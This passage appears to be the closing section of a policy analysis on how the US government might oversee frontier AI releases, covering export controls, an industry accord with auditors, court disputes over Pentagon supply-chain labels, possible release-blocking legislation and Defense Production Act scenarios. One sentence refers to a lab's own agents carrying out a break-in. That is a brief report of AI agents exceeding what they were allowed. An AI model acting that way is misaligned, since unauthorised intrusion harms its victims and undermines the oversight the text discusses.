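The next model that the NSA designates will be a better test than the events of June, because the benchmark and the framework now exist. The test would be most informative if a company on good terms with the White House wanted to release such a model against officials' advice. If the government allowed the release, the framework would be voluntary in practice, as claimed. If the Commerce Department again used export controls, other developers would have good reason to treat official approval as compulsory.

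The accord's deadlines offer an earlier test of the voluntary approach. If a company has no auditor by the new year, or its auditor reports a serious problem, the White House could make that public, restrict the company's federal contracts or do nothing. If a lab's own agents carried out another break-in, the response would show whether officials still think promises are enough. The Super Intelligence Force's report will matter most if it recommends powers that its charter did not mention, especially the power to place government staff inside labs.

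The courts could also change how much pressure the government can apply through its conditions of sale. If they let the Pentagon label an American company a supply-chain risk for refusing its terms, every developer with federal customers would have less room to bargain. A ruling against the government would reduce the February dispute to an ordinary lost contract.

Congress could pass a law letting the government block a release. Anthropic wants this, as long as the process is transparent and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction to be temporary and open to challenge in court. Such a law would be tighter control than anything in the table, but it would contradict the forecasters' expectation that the executive would act alone. It would leave developers in charge of their companies and let them appeal to a judge, an option Anthropic did not have in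 the 90 minutes it was reportedly given to comply.

Some acts by the president would clearly confirm the scenarios, such as using the Defense Production Act to give one lab another's computing power, putting officials on a committee that decides how a company uses its best model, or merging the leading labs into one project. No official has publicly proposed any of these.
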